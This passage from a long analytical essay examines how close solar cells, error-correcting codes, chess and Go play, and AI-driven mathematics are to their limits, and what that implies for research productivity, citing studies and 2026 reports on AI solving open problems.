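LONGi (2026) describes 33.7% as the limit for silicon cells, but that figure applies to the best possible single-junction material. The 28.29% cell would be at only 84% of that limit and would seem to have room for 19% more output, instead of the 4% that silicon's own limit allows. An error in the limit distorts estimates of the remaining room for improvement far more when a device is close to the limit.

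The main obstacle to selling tandem solar cells seems to be how long they last. In Xinhua's *Solar cell developed by China sets world efficiency record* (2026), Chinese researchers explain that the iodine and bromine in the perovskite layer tend to separate under light, which lowers the voltage. They added a molecule that suppresses this. Their cell kept 90% of its initial efficiency after 625 hours (26 days) of continuous illumination, but buyers expect a panel to work for decades. The cell has perovskite on an organic layer, but the same separation can occur in a mixed iodine-bromine layer on silicon.

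### Error-correcting codes

Every radio signal picks up noise, which makes the receiver mistake some bits for others. An error-correcting code adds redundant bits so that the receiver can work out which ones went wrong. In 1948 the mathematician Claude Shannon calculated how much information a noisy channel can carry:

bits per second = bandwidth × log₂(1 + signal power ÷ noise power)

Below this rate, some code makes errors as rare as the user wants. Above it, no code can.

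The formula also sets a minimum energy per bit. As a transmitter spreads the same power over a wider band, its capacity rises towards a fixed value, at which each bit requires energy equal to 0.69 times the noise power per unit of bandwidth. A narrower band requires more energy per bit. For a common type of signal in which half the transmitted bits are redundant, the minimum is about 1.04 times the noise power per unit of bandwidth.

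| Code | Date | Energy per bit, as a multiple of the minimum |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 8.7 |
| The code on the Voyager spacecraft | 1977 | 2.7 |
| Turbo code | 1993 | 1.12 |
| Low-density parity-check code | 2001 | 1.01 |

Engineers measure these gaps in decibels, a logarithmic scale on which 3 decibels is a factor of two. The turbo code by Claude Berrou and colleagues came within about half a decibel of Shannon's limit. The 2001 code by Sae-Young Chung and colleagues came within 0.04 decibels in simulation. Chung's group also designed a code that in theory would come within 0.0045 decibels, a gap of a tenth of a percent in energy.

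Before 1993 many engineers believed that practical codes couldn't get much closer than about 1.7 times the minimum, because beyond a point called the cutoff rate the decoding methods of the time took far too much computation. Turbo codes went past that point by passing successive guesses back and forth between two simple decoders. The practical limit for ammonia calls for similar caution, because experts estimate such limits from the methods they know, and a new method can exceed them without changing the theoretical limit.

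Robert Gallager invented low-density parity-check codes in the early 1960s, when computers were too slow to decode them at useful lengths, and other researchers rediscovered them in the 1990s. For thirty years, progress in coding was limited more by the cost of computing than by a lack of new ideas. A graph of the best code in use would have made the field look short of discoveries, although one of the best codes had already been published.

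The 1% that remained in 2001 was hardly worth pursuing. The simulated code also worked on blocks of 10 million bits, which take ten seconds to arrive at a million bits per second, far too long for a telephone call. Researchers turned to shorter blocks and to decoders that use less power. Wireless engineers also raised capacity by putting several antennas at each end, so that a transmitter can send separate streams at the same time. In favourable surroundings, capacity grows roughly in proportion to the number of antennas. Shannon's theorem still limits the capacity of a channel with several antennas, but the limit is higher than for a single antenna.

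### Efficiency and loss

Near a ceiling, efficiency figures can obscure some kinds of progress. Suppose a large electric motor draws 10 megawatts and turns 99% of it into motion. Its efficiency can rise by at most one percentage point, but its losses can still halve, from 100 kilowatts to 50. At $50 per megawatt-hour, that saves only about $22,000 a year on a bill of more than $4 million. But it also halves the heat that engineers have to remove, which matters if the motor sits in a cramped space.

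Measured progress in silicon solar cells depends heavily on the measure used. From November 2022 to September 2026, efficiency rose by 5.5%, the gap to the limit shrank by 57%, and total losses, including those that no single-junction cell could avoid, fell by only 2%. If LONGi kept closing a fifth of the gap every year, its efficiency gains would shrink toward zero, while the inverse of the gap would keep growing by 25% a year. An economist who used that inverse as A would find constant research productivity and no sign of a ceiling.

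Both calculations are correct, so the choice between them depends on what users value. Someone who buys a solar panel wants electricity, and for that purpose the gains are running out. For other products, the losses matter more. A component that works 99.9% of the time instead of 99% fails a tenth as often, and a machine with a hundred such parts, all essential, would work about 90% of the time instead of 37%. Reliability can therefore become much more valuable even when the percentage barely rises.

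### The world's energy use

Most of the world's energy goes through devices that are much further from their limits. Use Less Group's *Reducing global emissions by being more efficient* explains that this distance is usually measured by comparing the power that motors, engines and burners deliver with the most that could be extracted from the original fuels. Engineers who traced the world's energy from fuels through each kind of device put the overall conversion efficiency at 11%. If every device worked at its theoretical limit, demand for energy could fall by almost 90%.

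The figure is so low partly because heating wastes much of fuel's capacity to do work. A boiler that keeps a house at 20°C when it is 0°C outside might pass 90% of the fuel's energy into the rooms. By Carnot's formula, an ideal heat pump could deliver the same heat using work equal to only 7% of it. Measured against that ideal, the boiler is about 6% efficient. Even a boiler that passed on all of the fuel's energy would reach only about 7%. A heat pump can do better because it moves heat from outside instead of making it.

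The 11% is not a forecast, because theoretical limits assume perfect machines, many of which would have to run infinitely slowly, like the perfect ammonia plant. *Technical limits for energy conversion efficiency* instead estimates the efficiency each device could technically achieve, which leaves less room for improvement. It also separates conversion devices from passive systems, such as buildings and vehicle bodies, which hold or lose energy after a device has converted it. Better passive systems reduce the need for conversion. For example, a house that lost no heat would need no heating, whatever the efficiency of its boiler.

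The bounded equation adds only 0.12 to the β of a technology at 11% of its ceiling. If progress in energy use has become harder overall, nearness to the physical limit is a poor explanation, even though a few processes have come close to their limits.

### Why finished technologies are weak evidence

Silicon solar cells and error-correcting codes are among the clearest cases of a field approaching a ceiling, but they are not representative of technology as a whole. Theory gives exact limits mostly for tasks whose performance has a single physical measure, such as converting energy or sending bits. Nobody can calculate the best possible medicine or the most useful computer program. Examples of known ceilings therefore come from the fields where limits are easiest to calculate, and people tend to pick the ones that have nearly been reached.

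The number of finished technologies is also a poor guide to how much progress remains, since it can only go up. Suppose inventors start a new technology every two years, and each takes 80 years to reach its ceiling. After 200 years they have started 100 technologies and finished 60. After 400 years they have started 200 and finished 160. The finished share has risen from 60% to 80%, but 40 technologies are still improving, as many as before. Even if inventors had stopped starting new technologies in year 390, the number finished by year 400 would be the same.

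## Chess and Go

The rules of a board game limit how well it can be played, just as physics limits the efficiency of a solar cell. Chess and Go are finite games in which both players see the whole board, so every position has a result that perfect play would produce, and nobody can do better than that against a perfect opponent. Nobody knows that result for the starting position of full-size chess or Go. Both games have long records of human play, and programs later surpassed the best players, so it is possible to check whether a plateau in human play was the ceiling.

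### Ratings compare players with each other

Chess players have an Elo rating, which rises when they score better than expected and falls when they score worse. A win counts as 1 and a draw as half. The expected score depends only on the difference between the two ratings:

expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((opponent's rating − own rating) ÷ 400))

A player rated 200 points above an opponent should score about 0.76 per game on average. Adding 100 points to everyone's rating would change none of these predictions, so we can't tell from ratings whether all players have improved together. Magnus Carlsen has topped every official list since July 2011, according to *Keymer Storms To No. 4, Gukesh Back in Top 10* (2025). His rating was 2840 in both December 2016 (ChessBase, *The new Fide ranking*, 2016) and March 2026 (*Van Foreest Enters Top-20 In March Rating List*, 2026). These equal ratings show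 only that his strength relative to other players was about the same, so they don't establish a plateau in how well he plays.

*Technology Shocks, Relative Performance Measures, and Outcomes* (Ben-Moshe and Genesove, 2026) uses draws to detect improvement shared by all players. Strong players draw with each other more often than weak ones do, so a rising share of draws at the same ratings suggests that everyone is playing better. In 3.9 million tournament games, the share of draws rose from about 24% before the pandemic to 28% from late 2021, while the median rating fell from 1951 to 1928. The rise also appears when the same two players meet again with the same colours. After the pandemic, players rated 2000 had results like those of players rated 2144 before it, and players rated 1700 had results like those of players rated 1906.

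Ben-Moshe and Genesove suggest that the cause was Stockfish 12, the September 2020 version of a free chess program (an "engine"), which introduced a neural network. But they don't observe moves or engine use, and the pandemic was disrupting tournaments when Stockfish 12 came out. Some of the extra draws could also come from players memorising safer openings, in which case the draws would exaggerate how much the rest of their play improved.

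### Chess moves since 1890

A more direct method is to compare each move with a strong engine's choice. The engine must be better than the players, because a program of human strength could not recognise play above its own level, as *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) points out.

Uwe Sunde and colleagues applied this method to 1.6 million moves from more than 24,000 professional games between 1890 and 2014, according to Scimex, a science news service. They left out memorised opening moves, Nautilus reports. Players' performance rose steadily through the twentieth century and faster in the 1990s, according to the World Economic Forum's *This study of 1.6 million chess moves found the age we hit* (2020). World championship results fit this trend. Three-quarters of the games in the 1886 match had a winner, compared with less than a quarter of the slow games in Carlsen's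 five title matches, according to The Spectator's *Lengthy Correspondence* (2022).

The faster rise in the 1990s coincided with the spread of computers, which gave players databases and engines to train with. That rise may overstate the improvement if players copied habits, including mistakes, that the benchmark engine shares. *Decisions and Performance Under Bounded Rationality* (2020), which scores human moves in a similar way, used Stockfish 8 with a limited search, at an estimated rating of 3150. *Neural Networks for Chess* (2022) gives an example in which Stockfish 14 evaluates one of Stockfish 8's moves as a blunder. Such errors matter little when the players are hundreds of points weaker than the engine, but they make the engine a poor guide to perfect play.

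### Go stood still for 66 years

In Go, players take turns placing stones to surround territory. Draws are very rare, so counting them would reveal nothing. *Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) studied 5.8 million professional moves from 1950 to 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game, where players seem to learn most from AI.

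The benchmark was KataGo, a superhuman Go program. For every human move, KataGo found its own best move and estimated the player's chance of winning after each move. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points, so if the chance is 52% after KataGo's move and 49% after the human's, the human's move scores 97.

The quality of professional Go moves was nearly flat from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply. In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program from Google's DeepMind, beat the former world champion Lee Sedol, and other superhuman programs followed within about a year. Afterwards, a typical professional move was better by about 0.6 percentage points of winning chances. Over a player's 30 moves in the first 60 of a game, the gains add up to roughly 18 percentage points. The gain in a game between two people would probably be smaller, because the estimates come from the Go program KataGo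 and assume very strong play after each move.

Shin and colleagues call a move novel if it is the first in its game to produce a sequence that no earlier game in the database contains. Before 2016, novel moves scored about 0.61 points worse than other moves. Afterwards, the gap was 0.09 points, because novel moves improved by 1.1 points and other moves by 0.6. Players also left known sequences earlier in the game.

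Shin and colleagues don't calculate what share of the total gain came from novelty. Each game has only one novel move among the 60, so these moves can directly account for only about 3% of the gain. Their indirect effect could be much larger, since every later move follows from a sequence nobody had played before, and more than half of the novel moves came before the tenth move.

Memorisation doesn't seem to explain most of the improvement. About 40% of the professionals' moves matched KataGo's choice, but the other 60% improved too. Moves 21 to 50 improved as well, although 99% of games had left every known sequence by then, and so did replies made just after an opponent departed from the best line. Shin and colleagues also added 600,000 moves from games between AI players to the database, as if they had been played before 2016, and human play still became more novel after that.

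These tests don't show how much each player memorised, and comparing the periods can't prove that AI caused the change. But the timing is hard to explain without AI, after 66 years of so little progress. Lee said AlphaGo had made him wonder whether the moves he knew were right.

In 2015, research productivity in Go, measured as improvement divided by the effort of professional players, would have been close to zero, as it would be at a ceiling. Yet professionals improved within a few years of seeing better play, without needing a longer education, so the burden of knowledge is a poor explanation for the plateau. A better explanation is that players kept to familiar strategies and learned from others who did the same.

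### Programs that learned without human games

AlphaGo first learned from human games, which might have limited it to human ideas. Its successor AlphaGo Zero, introduced in 2017, started with only the rules and random play. Its neural network assigns a probability to each possible move and estimates who will win. A search uses these outputs to look several moves ahead, and it usually chooses a better move than the network's first guess. The program plays against itself this way, and training brings the network's move probabilities closer to the search's choices and its win estimates closer to the final results. The improved network makes the next search stronger, and the cycle repeats.

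According to *Neural Networks for Chess*, the self-taught network was worse at predicting human moves than one trained on human games, yet it played better. So the record of human play was incomplete, and learning to imitate it could lead a program away from the best moves.

DeepMind then applied the same method to chess and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, with a program called AlphaZero. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports a match against Stockfish 8, with one minute per move, in which AlphaZero won 28 games, drew 72 and lost none. That score of 64% corresponds to a lead of about 100 Elo points.

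AlphaZero's chess mostly agreed with human theory and revealed no secret shortcuts, according to *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), a forecasting essay. Human chess players had apparently been exploring roughly the right strategies, and their play was still improving when programs overtook them. In Go, however, professionals had for decades missed better moves in positions they knew well.

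### The best human and the best program in 2026

Carlsen had the highest human rating in March 2026, at 2840. CCRL (2026), a group that tests chess engines, rated Stockfish 18 at 4103 that February. Taken at face value, the gap of 1,263 points means that Carlsen would draw about one game in 700 and lose the rest.

Carlsen's and Stockfish's ratings aren't directly comparable. Carlsen's comes from slow games against people, and Stockfish's comes from fast games against other programs. The two pools share no opponents, so each scale has its own arbitrary zero point. The CCRL list is also for Fischer Random, a variant that shuffles the back-row pieces at the start.

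IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in the 1990s, could calculate 200 million positions a second. *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022) cites an estimate that a modern chess program would have played at Kasparov's level on an ordinary 1994 desktop computer. By that estimate, chess programs would have improved greatly even without faster machines.

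### Games with a known ceiling

Computer scientists distinguish three ways of solving a game. An ultra-weak solution establishes the result of perfect play without giving a strategy for achieving it. A weak solution also gives a strategy that achieves that result from the starting position, and a strong solution gives the right result for every position that could arise.

*Checker is solved* (2007), by Jonathan Schaeffer of the University of Alberta and his colleagues, weakly solved checkers by proving that perfect play leads to a draw. The game has about 5 × 10^20 positions, and the proof took 18 years on dozens of computers. Schaeffer's program had already far surpassed human players more than a decade before the proof established this ceiling, according to Scientific American's *Computers Solve Checkers*.

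The proof didn't require examining every position. Showing that a player can avoid losing takes only one good reply to each of the opponent's moves. A game with 10 choices per turn that lasts 10 turns has 10 billion possible sequences of moves, but a proof that neither side can force a win needs to follow only about 200,000 of them if the search always tries the best move first.

*Othello is Solved* (Takizawa, 2023), a preprint, claims a weak solution of Othello, finding that perfect play ends in a draw, as in checkers. Othello is much larger than checkers, with about 10^28 positions. Takizawa used a modified Othello program to predict results, selected a set of positions with 36 empty squares that would prove the draw if the predictions were right, and solved those positions exactly on a supercomputer. Where a prediction was wrong, he added the correct result and chose more positions to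 solve. He published the data and programs for others to check. He notes that human experts had already expected a draw, so people can be right about the result of perfect play, the ceiling in this game, without being able to play perfectly.

A weak solution guarantees at least a draw, but it doesn't have to find the best way to punish a mistake. *Semi-Strongly solved* (2024) proposes a stricter standard that also covers every position that can arise when at least one player makes no errors. The paper solves Othello to this standard on a smaller 6×6 board.

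Chess remains unsolved. Databases called tablebases give the exact result for every position with up to seven pieces, but they don't directly cover positions with more. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016) uses them to score human mistakes without relying on an engine's evaluations.

### How close chess engines are to perfect play

Most experts have long expected chess to be a draw with perfect play, and Wilhelm Steinitz, the first world champion, said so in the nineteenth century. If they are right, even a perfect player can't win unless its opponent makes a mistake. The Elo formula then converts the share of games an engine would lose to a perfect player into the rating gap between them.

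| Games lost to a perfect player | Engine's average score | Elo points below perfect play |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 191 |
| 10% | 0.45 | 35 |
| 2% | 0.49 | 7 |

Nobody has a perfect player to test against, so people rely on indirect evidence, such as whether more thinking time still helps an engine or whether new versions still beat old ones. The table also depends on which perfect player one imagines. One that aimed only to avoid losing might play dull moves that gave its opponent few chances to make mistakes.

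The strongest evidence that engines are close to perfect play comes from correspondence chess, where players have days to think and may use engines. In *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, Jon Edwards writes that strong events now regularly end without a single win. He became the 32nd world champion with only two more wins than losses, and one of those wins came from a clerical error. Hans Berliner had won the fifth championship with twelve more wins than losses. In the 28th final, 87% of games were draws, according to The Washington Times (2016). In a forum discussion of the 33rd, *ICCF World Championship 33 Final* (2023), one commenter counted 55 draws so far, and another expected that the only win might come from someone miscopying an engine's move.

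Draws can also hide mistakes that both sides share. In one of Edwards's earlier games, the engines of the time recommended castling, but he found a rook move that won. Had he castled, the game would probably have ended in a draw and looked like excellent play by both sides. Edwards thinks neural networks have fixed most of these weaknesses, but present engines could still make mistakes that only a stronger program would reveal.

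Other evidence suggests that engines have room to improve. *Diversifying AI* (2023), from DeepMind, notes that the top programs get stronger with each season of the main computer championship but blunder when their search is short. *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks* (2023) found that Leela, one of the strongest engines, violates logical rules that correct evaluations must satisfy. In a fast-play list from February 2026, *Stockfish 18 for STC Rating List*, the fifth-ranked engine drew 67% of its 68,778 games, so about a third had a winner.

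The best chess engines may well be within a few dozen rating points of perfect play when they start from the normal position and have hours to think. This assumes that chess is a draw and that engines don't share many serious errors. They are probably much further from perfect play in fast games, or in difficult positions where one side has to defend precisely.

### Returns to research on engines

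Erdil and colleagues also fitted Jones's equation to Stockfish data from 2013 to 2024. They measured technology, A, by how much less computation each new version needs to reach the same strength. They counted research effort as the number of tests run each day on Fishtest, the project's system for testing changes on volunteers' computers.

Erdil and colleagues estimate a β of 0.48 and a λ of 0.39. Each doubling of efficiency therefore reduced research productivity by 28%, and doubling the number of tests sped up progress by only 31%. To keep efficiency growing at the same rate, the project would need about 2.3 times as many tests a day each time efficiency doubled. Bloom and colleagues' estimate for the American economy implies a factor of more than eight.

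Dividing growth in efficiency, 55% a year, by growth in tests, 23% a year, gives a return of 2.4, which is higher than the fitted estimate of 0.825, the ratio of λ to β. With the fitted ratio, efficiency growth would slow to about 19% a year if the number of tests kept growing by 23%. Machines' progress in chess would then slow for the same reason that human research does.

Fishtest is an imperfect measure of research effort because it counts experiments, while people still think of most of the changes. Volunteers may also run more tests when progress looks promising, which would make tests seem more effective than they are. The data also include a jump in 2020, when Stockfish adopted neural networks. AlphaZero had popularized that approach, and the count of Stockfish tests leaves out the work behind it. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Stockfish matched a given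 strength of Leela by examining about 81,000 positions per move with its neural network, compared with about 4.1 million with its older hand-written formula for judging positions. The network takes longer to evaluate each position, so the saving in time is less than fiftyfold.

More recent gains have hardly shrunk. The developers report that Stockfish 16 gained up to 50 Elo points over its predecessor, Stockfish 17 and Stockfish 18 up to 46 each, and Stockfish 19, released in 2026, up to 44. These figures are maxima and releases come at irregular intervals, so the figures don't give a yearly rate of progress. Testers also often start games from lopsided openings, because programs this strong would otherwise draw too often to be told apart. Gains measured that way can continue after play from the normal starting position has nearly stopped improving, so whether progress seems to be ending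 depends on the measure, as it does with solar cells.

### Why science is harder to search than a board game

Professional Go players stopped improving for decades while still far from the game's ceiling, so a similar plateau in a science would be weak evidence that discoveries are running out. But programs escaped the plateau by relying on features of Go that most sciences lack.

A Go program has the exact rules, so it can simulate any game accurately, whereas biologists are still trying to discover the rules of the systems they study. A game also ends with a clear result within minutes and uses little electricity. Stockfish 19's developers trained its network on hundreds of billions of positions, while a single drug trial can take a year or more to answer one question. Most theories and inventions also have no single agreed score to improve.

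Mathematics and AI development come closer to chess and Go than most sciences do, because a computer can check a formal proof and AI developers can quickly test many changes to their own systems. In most of science, an AI system would have to learn mainly from what people have already published, and would start with many of their habits. AlphaGo Zero could learn without human games because it could produce millions of its own, but a system looking for new medicines could learn without published research only if someone ran the experiments.

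## Open problems in mathematics

Mathematicians keep lists of unsolved problems, and a computer can check a proof if someone writes it in a language such as Lean, in which every step must follow from the ones before. An AI system that solves one of these problems has gone beyond what people had achieved, as the Go programs did. The record since late 2025 therefore tests whether the problems had stayed unsolved because they were too hard for anyone or because people lacked the time, the knowledge or the right idea of where to look.

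### From old papers to a famous conjecture

The best-known list comes from Paul Erdős (1913–1996), who posed many hundreds of problems. The mathematician Thomas Bloom (not the economist behind the 41-fold estimate) began collecting them on a website in 2023. By September 2026 the site held 1,217 problems, 652 of them unsolved, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026).

The first big claim that AI had solved open problems was wrong. In October 2025 Kevin Weil of OpenAI announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems. *AI and Math State of the Art* explains that GPT-5 had found ten existing papers with the answers and had proved nothing new. Thomas Bloom, who curates the list of problems, had missed those answers, and he called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation".

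Some entries had attracted little interest. Problem 1102 dates from 1981, but the first comment on its page came in October 2025, according to Quanta Magazine. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, describe an early attempt to measure how often AI succeeds on such problems. In it, Tsoukalas and colleagues ran an AI system on all 353 Erdős statements that volunteers had by then written in Lean. The system settled nine statements (2.5%), which amounted to only four clearly solved problems because some statements were variants or parts of a problem.

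In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on First Proof, a set of ten research questions whose answers mathematicians had found but not yet published. At least a couple of the questions had gone unsolved for years, according to OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026). On seven of the ten problems in a second round, expert referees gave a passing grade to at least one of four AI systems.

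In May, an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's 80-year-old unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The mathematician Jacob Tsimerman had tried to disprove it and failed, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. In July, Levent Alpöge presented a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which concerns when a polynomial map can be undone by another, and credited Claude Fable 5 with finding it.

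In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten results on long-standing problems. OpenAI said that finding all ten cost roughly $2,000 in computing (quoted by thezvi in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*). Willison (2026) noted that OpenAI had not disclosed how many other problems it had paid to attempt without success.

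### Sixty-eight problems on a fixed budget

Adamczewski and Bloom quote Terence Tao making the same complaint about AI mathematics in general, in a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians: "Successes are announced and failures are not." He added that outsiders rarely know what the attempts cost, how much human experts guided them, or how much of the solution was already published. The FrontierMath Erdős benchmark is designed to fill most of these gaps.

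Thomas Bloom chose the 68 open problems he considered most interesting and difficult. He included a problem only if a human solution would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. He estimated that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre by August 2026. An AI system receives a problem as a statement in Lean and has to prove or disprove it without human help or internet access. It gets one attempt, which can cost at most $300 and last at most 72 hours. It can use a computer algebra system and an offline library of 476,000 mathematics papers.

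A pre-release version of GPT-6 Astra solved two problems. The other four models tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5, solved none. At $300 per attempt and a 3% success rate, each solution costs about $10,000, including failed attempts.

Adamczewski and Bloom then gave Astra more attempts, usually with larger budgets.

| Problem | Successful attempts | Cost of each solution |
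|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |
| 56 others | 0 of 172 | |

Infrastructure failures and the improvised schedule left the other seven problems without a comparable series of finished attempts. The rest split sharply into solved and unsolved. All 172 attempts on the 56 unsolved problems failed, which would have had less than a 5% chance of happening if Astra's average chance of success had been above 1.7% per attempt. The fourteen successful attempts cost under $4,600 in total, but all the attempts cost more than $220,000, or about $44,000 for each problem solved. That is over four times the figure from the single-attempt test. A price that counts only successful searches, as OpenAI's $2,000 appears to, can greatly understate the real cost.

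The scores may also understate what the models can do. A model can find a correct argument but run out of money while translating it into Lean, particularly if the argument relies on theorems that are not yet in Lean's library. The unit distance disproof was 18 pages long in ordinary mathematical prose and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mostly for this reason.

### The October release

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* announced the publication of results from an unreleased model. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the model tried roughly 4,000 problems in an evaluation, which produced 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, calculate that OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 families and a solution of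 special cases for another 27%. OpenAI would then be claiming full solutions to about 6% of the 4,000 problems.

OpenAI says the average result took as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, which Leech and colleagues very roughly price at $100 to $1,000. If failed attempts cost as much, each published family cost about $1,000 to $11,000. Some results took more computing, including the one on the Riemann zeta function, for which OpenAI did not use its standard procedure.

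About 42% of the 372 main results (roughly 156) have a Lean proof. OpenAI had promised to add more Lean proofs, but Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) still gave that share in late November. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the day after publication because one had a sign error and the other two depended on that manuscript, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). It corrected another 14 for problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses or citations, according to Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems*.

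Nobody seems to have counted how many results independent mathematicians have checked. The advisory group that OpenAI consulted about the release has not endorsed the findings, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be right or repairable, but thinks some proofs without Lean versions will contain errors, possibly serious ones. The three withdrawals out of 722 papers therefore give only a minimum for the error rate.

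A Lean proof establishes that a formal statement is true, but not that the statement matches the problem people care about. By 10 October, nobody had confirmed the match for the release as a whole. A mismatch is less likely for the zeta result, because its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a standard definition of the function. Someone outside OpenAI has also repeated the computer check.

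In September OpenAI published a solution to a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. A team led by Anders Hansen of Cambridge found that the Lean proof doesn't match the argument in the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Hansen still thinks the Lean proof solves the problem.

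In late October OpenAI also claimed to have proved the existence of pure Yang–Mills theory, which is part of a prize problem in mathematical physics. Peter Woit of Columbia University objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official problem statement excludes the weak kind of existence OpenAI proved, unless it comes with further properties. If Woit is right, the theorem can be correct without solving that part of the problem as stated. A group of physicists initially withheld the 1,147-page proof and released it after criticism.

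### How hard people had tried

Many of the Erdős problems that AI solved before August 2026 were obscure. Thomas Bloom says they were forgotten until his website made them popular, and that their solutions were straightforward modifications of known techniques. He makes an exception for three, including the unit distance conjecture, which were famous in their fields and the subject of numerous papers, and calls their solution "a watershed moment". Later results include several on problems that mathematicians had worked on for a long time.

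| Problem | How long open | Earlier work | What the solution used |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's ten Erdős problems | Already solved | Published solutions | The existing papers |
| Unit distances | 80 years | Numerous papers and partial results | A deep theorem already in the literature |
| Erdős problem 1 | 95 years | Several improved bounds | Matrices built with linear algebra |
| A strip free of zeros for the Riemann zeta function | Over 160 years | Intense, as a step toward the Riemann hypothesis | Two existing methods, made compatible |

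Problem 1 is to find how small the largest member of a set of n whole numbers can be if no two subsets have the same sum. The first n powers of two have this property. Erdős conjectured in 1931 that no such set could have a largest member smaller than theirs by more than a constant factor, and Astra disproved this.

A problem that has been open for a long time may be easier than its age suggests, because the last idea needed to solve it may be recent. OpenAI originally said that the problems in its August release had seen no progress on the main result for at least a decade. According to Scientific American, experts found that two of the most exciting solutions used ideas from recent papers without properly citing them. People had had little time to use those ideas.

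Another possible obstacle is that experts expect the wrong answer, which may be partly why Problem 74 stayed open. The problem is about colouring the points of a network so that no line joins two points of the same colour. It concerns networks that are nearly bipartite, meaning that two colours are enough once a few lines are deleted. Erdős and two colleagues suspected that such a network could still need infinitely many colours, however few lines had to be deleted. Astra showed that three colours are enough if the number of deleted lines grows slowly enough with the size of the network. The argument is elementary, and Astra succeeded in all six attempts, apparently with three distinct proofs.

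### Whether AI only cleared the easy problems

If AI had mostly solved neglected easy problems, its success rate should fall as they run out. The record of one model, Astra, fits this. It solved a few of the 68 problems quickly and then failed 172 times on others. Leech and colleagues also point out that OpenAI's result of 372 families out of 4,000 problems is a much lower success rate than the 45% in an earlier announcement.

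That comparison is weak because the two figures come from different sets of problems. OpenAI says it expanded its evaluations after the model saturated its existing mathematics tests, so the new problems may have been harder. It also published only the results it judged significant, so the 372 families may understate how much the model solved.

The fixed list of 68 problems is better evidence, and it suggests the opposite. By 29 October people and AI systems had solved 17 of them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), up from Astra's five. OpenAI's October release solved many of them. Astra had finished repeated attempts at all but seven of the 63 problems it failed to solve, so at least five of the 12 new solutions were to problems it had failed more than once. The budgets for these solutions are unknown, and the count includes any that people found without AI, so 17 of 68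 is not comparable with Astra's 3%. But a shortage of easy problems can't explain why the total more than tripled in two months.

Running Astra again solved three more problems at great expense. In Kortum's model, this is equivalent to drawing more often from the same distribution. Later work, including a newer model's, solved another 12. This suggests that progress on the list has come more from better searchers than from repeated attempts, although nobody has yet compared the two at equal cost.

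Leech and colleagues count apparent proofs of 90 problems (18%) from a list of the 500 most important in mathematics, twice the share for the whole evaluation. AI systems ranked the problems, and OpenAI's preference for significant results would raise the figure. Even so, the model's successes are probably not limited to unimportant problems.

The other explanation is that AI got past the limits of human time and breadth of knowledge. The zeta result depends on making two existing methods work together, a step a narrow specialist could miss. Thomas Bloom also expects that some famous problems may need only a small change to known methods. In a separate test on open conjectures, giving models a searchable offline collection of papers made no difference to their success, so any benefit from breadth probably comes from what the models learned in training.

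Persistence may matter for some problems, such as finding a counterexample among a huge number of candidates, but only 21% of the October results are counterexamples, and most of the rest are general proofs. Shared expectations also appear to have limited people. Several mathematicians said that the answers to some of the October questions, like the answer to problem 74, went against what experts believed.

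Matrix multiplication may be another case. Multiplying two large n × n tables of numbers takes a number of steps that grows as a power of n, and that power cannot be below 2. Between 1990 and 2024, researchers lowered the best known power only from 2.376 to 2.371, which makes the field look close to its limit. *OpenAI Math Collection* (Fortnow, 2026) lists a claimed proof, from the October release, that a power of 2.25 is enough. If the proof holds, progress had slowed because researchers were stuck, not because the field was near a ceiling at 2.37.

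### Cheaper proofs, costly understanding

These results are good evidence that the effort people must spend searching for solutions held back at least part of mathematics. Problem 1 had been open since 1931, and one of Astra's solutions took 27 hours and $405. The average cost per solution, including failed attempts, was $44,000, which is less than a year's pay for most American mathematics professors but excludes the cost of training the model.

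It is impossible to say how much research productivity in mathematics has risen, or what its β will be from here. Nobody recorded how many years people spent on each problem, and problems have no common unit that would turn a list of solutions into a growth rate. A reliable figure would require running each new model on the same unsolved problems, with the same budget and number of attempts, and publishing the failures as well. Sutherland has asked OpenAI to publish the thousands of problems its model didn't solve.

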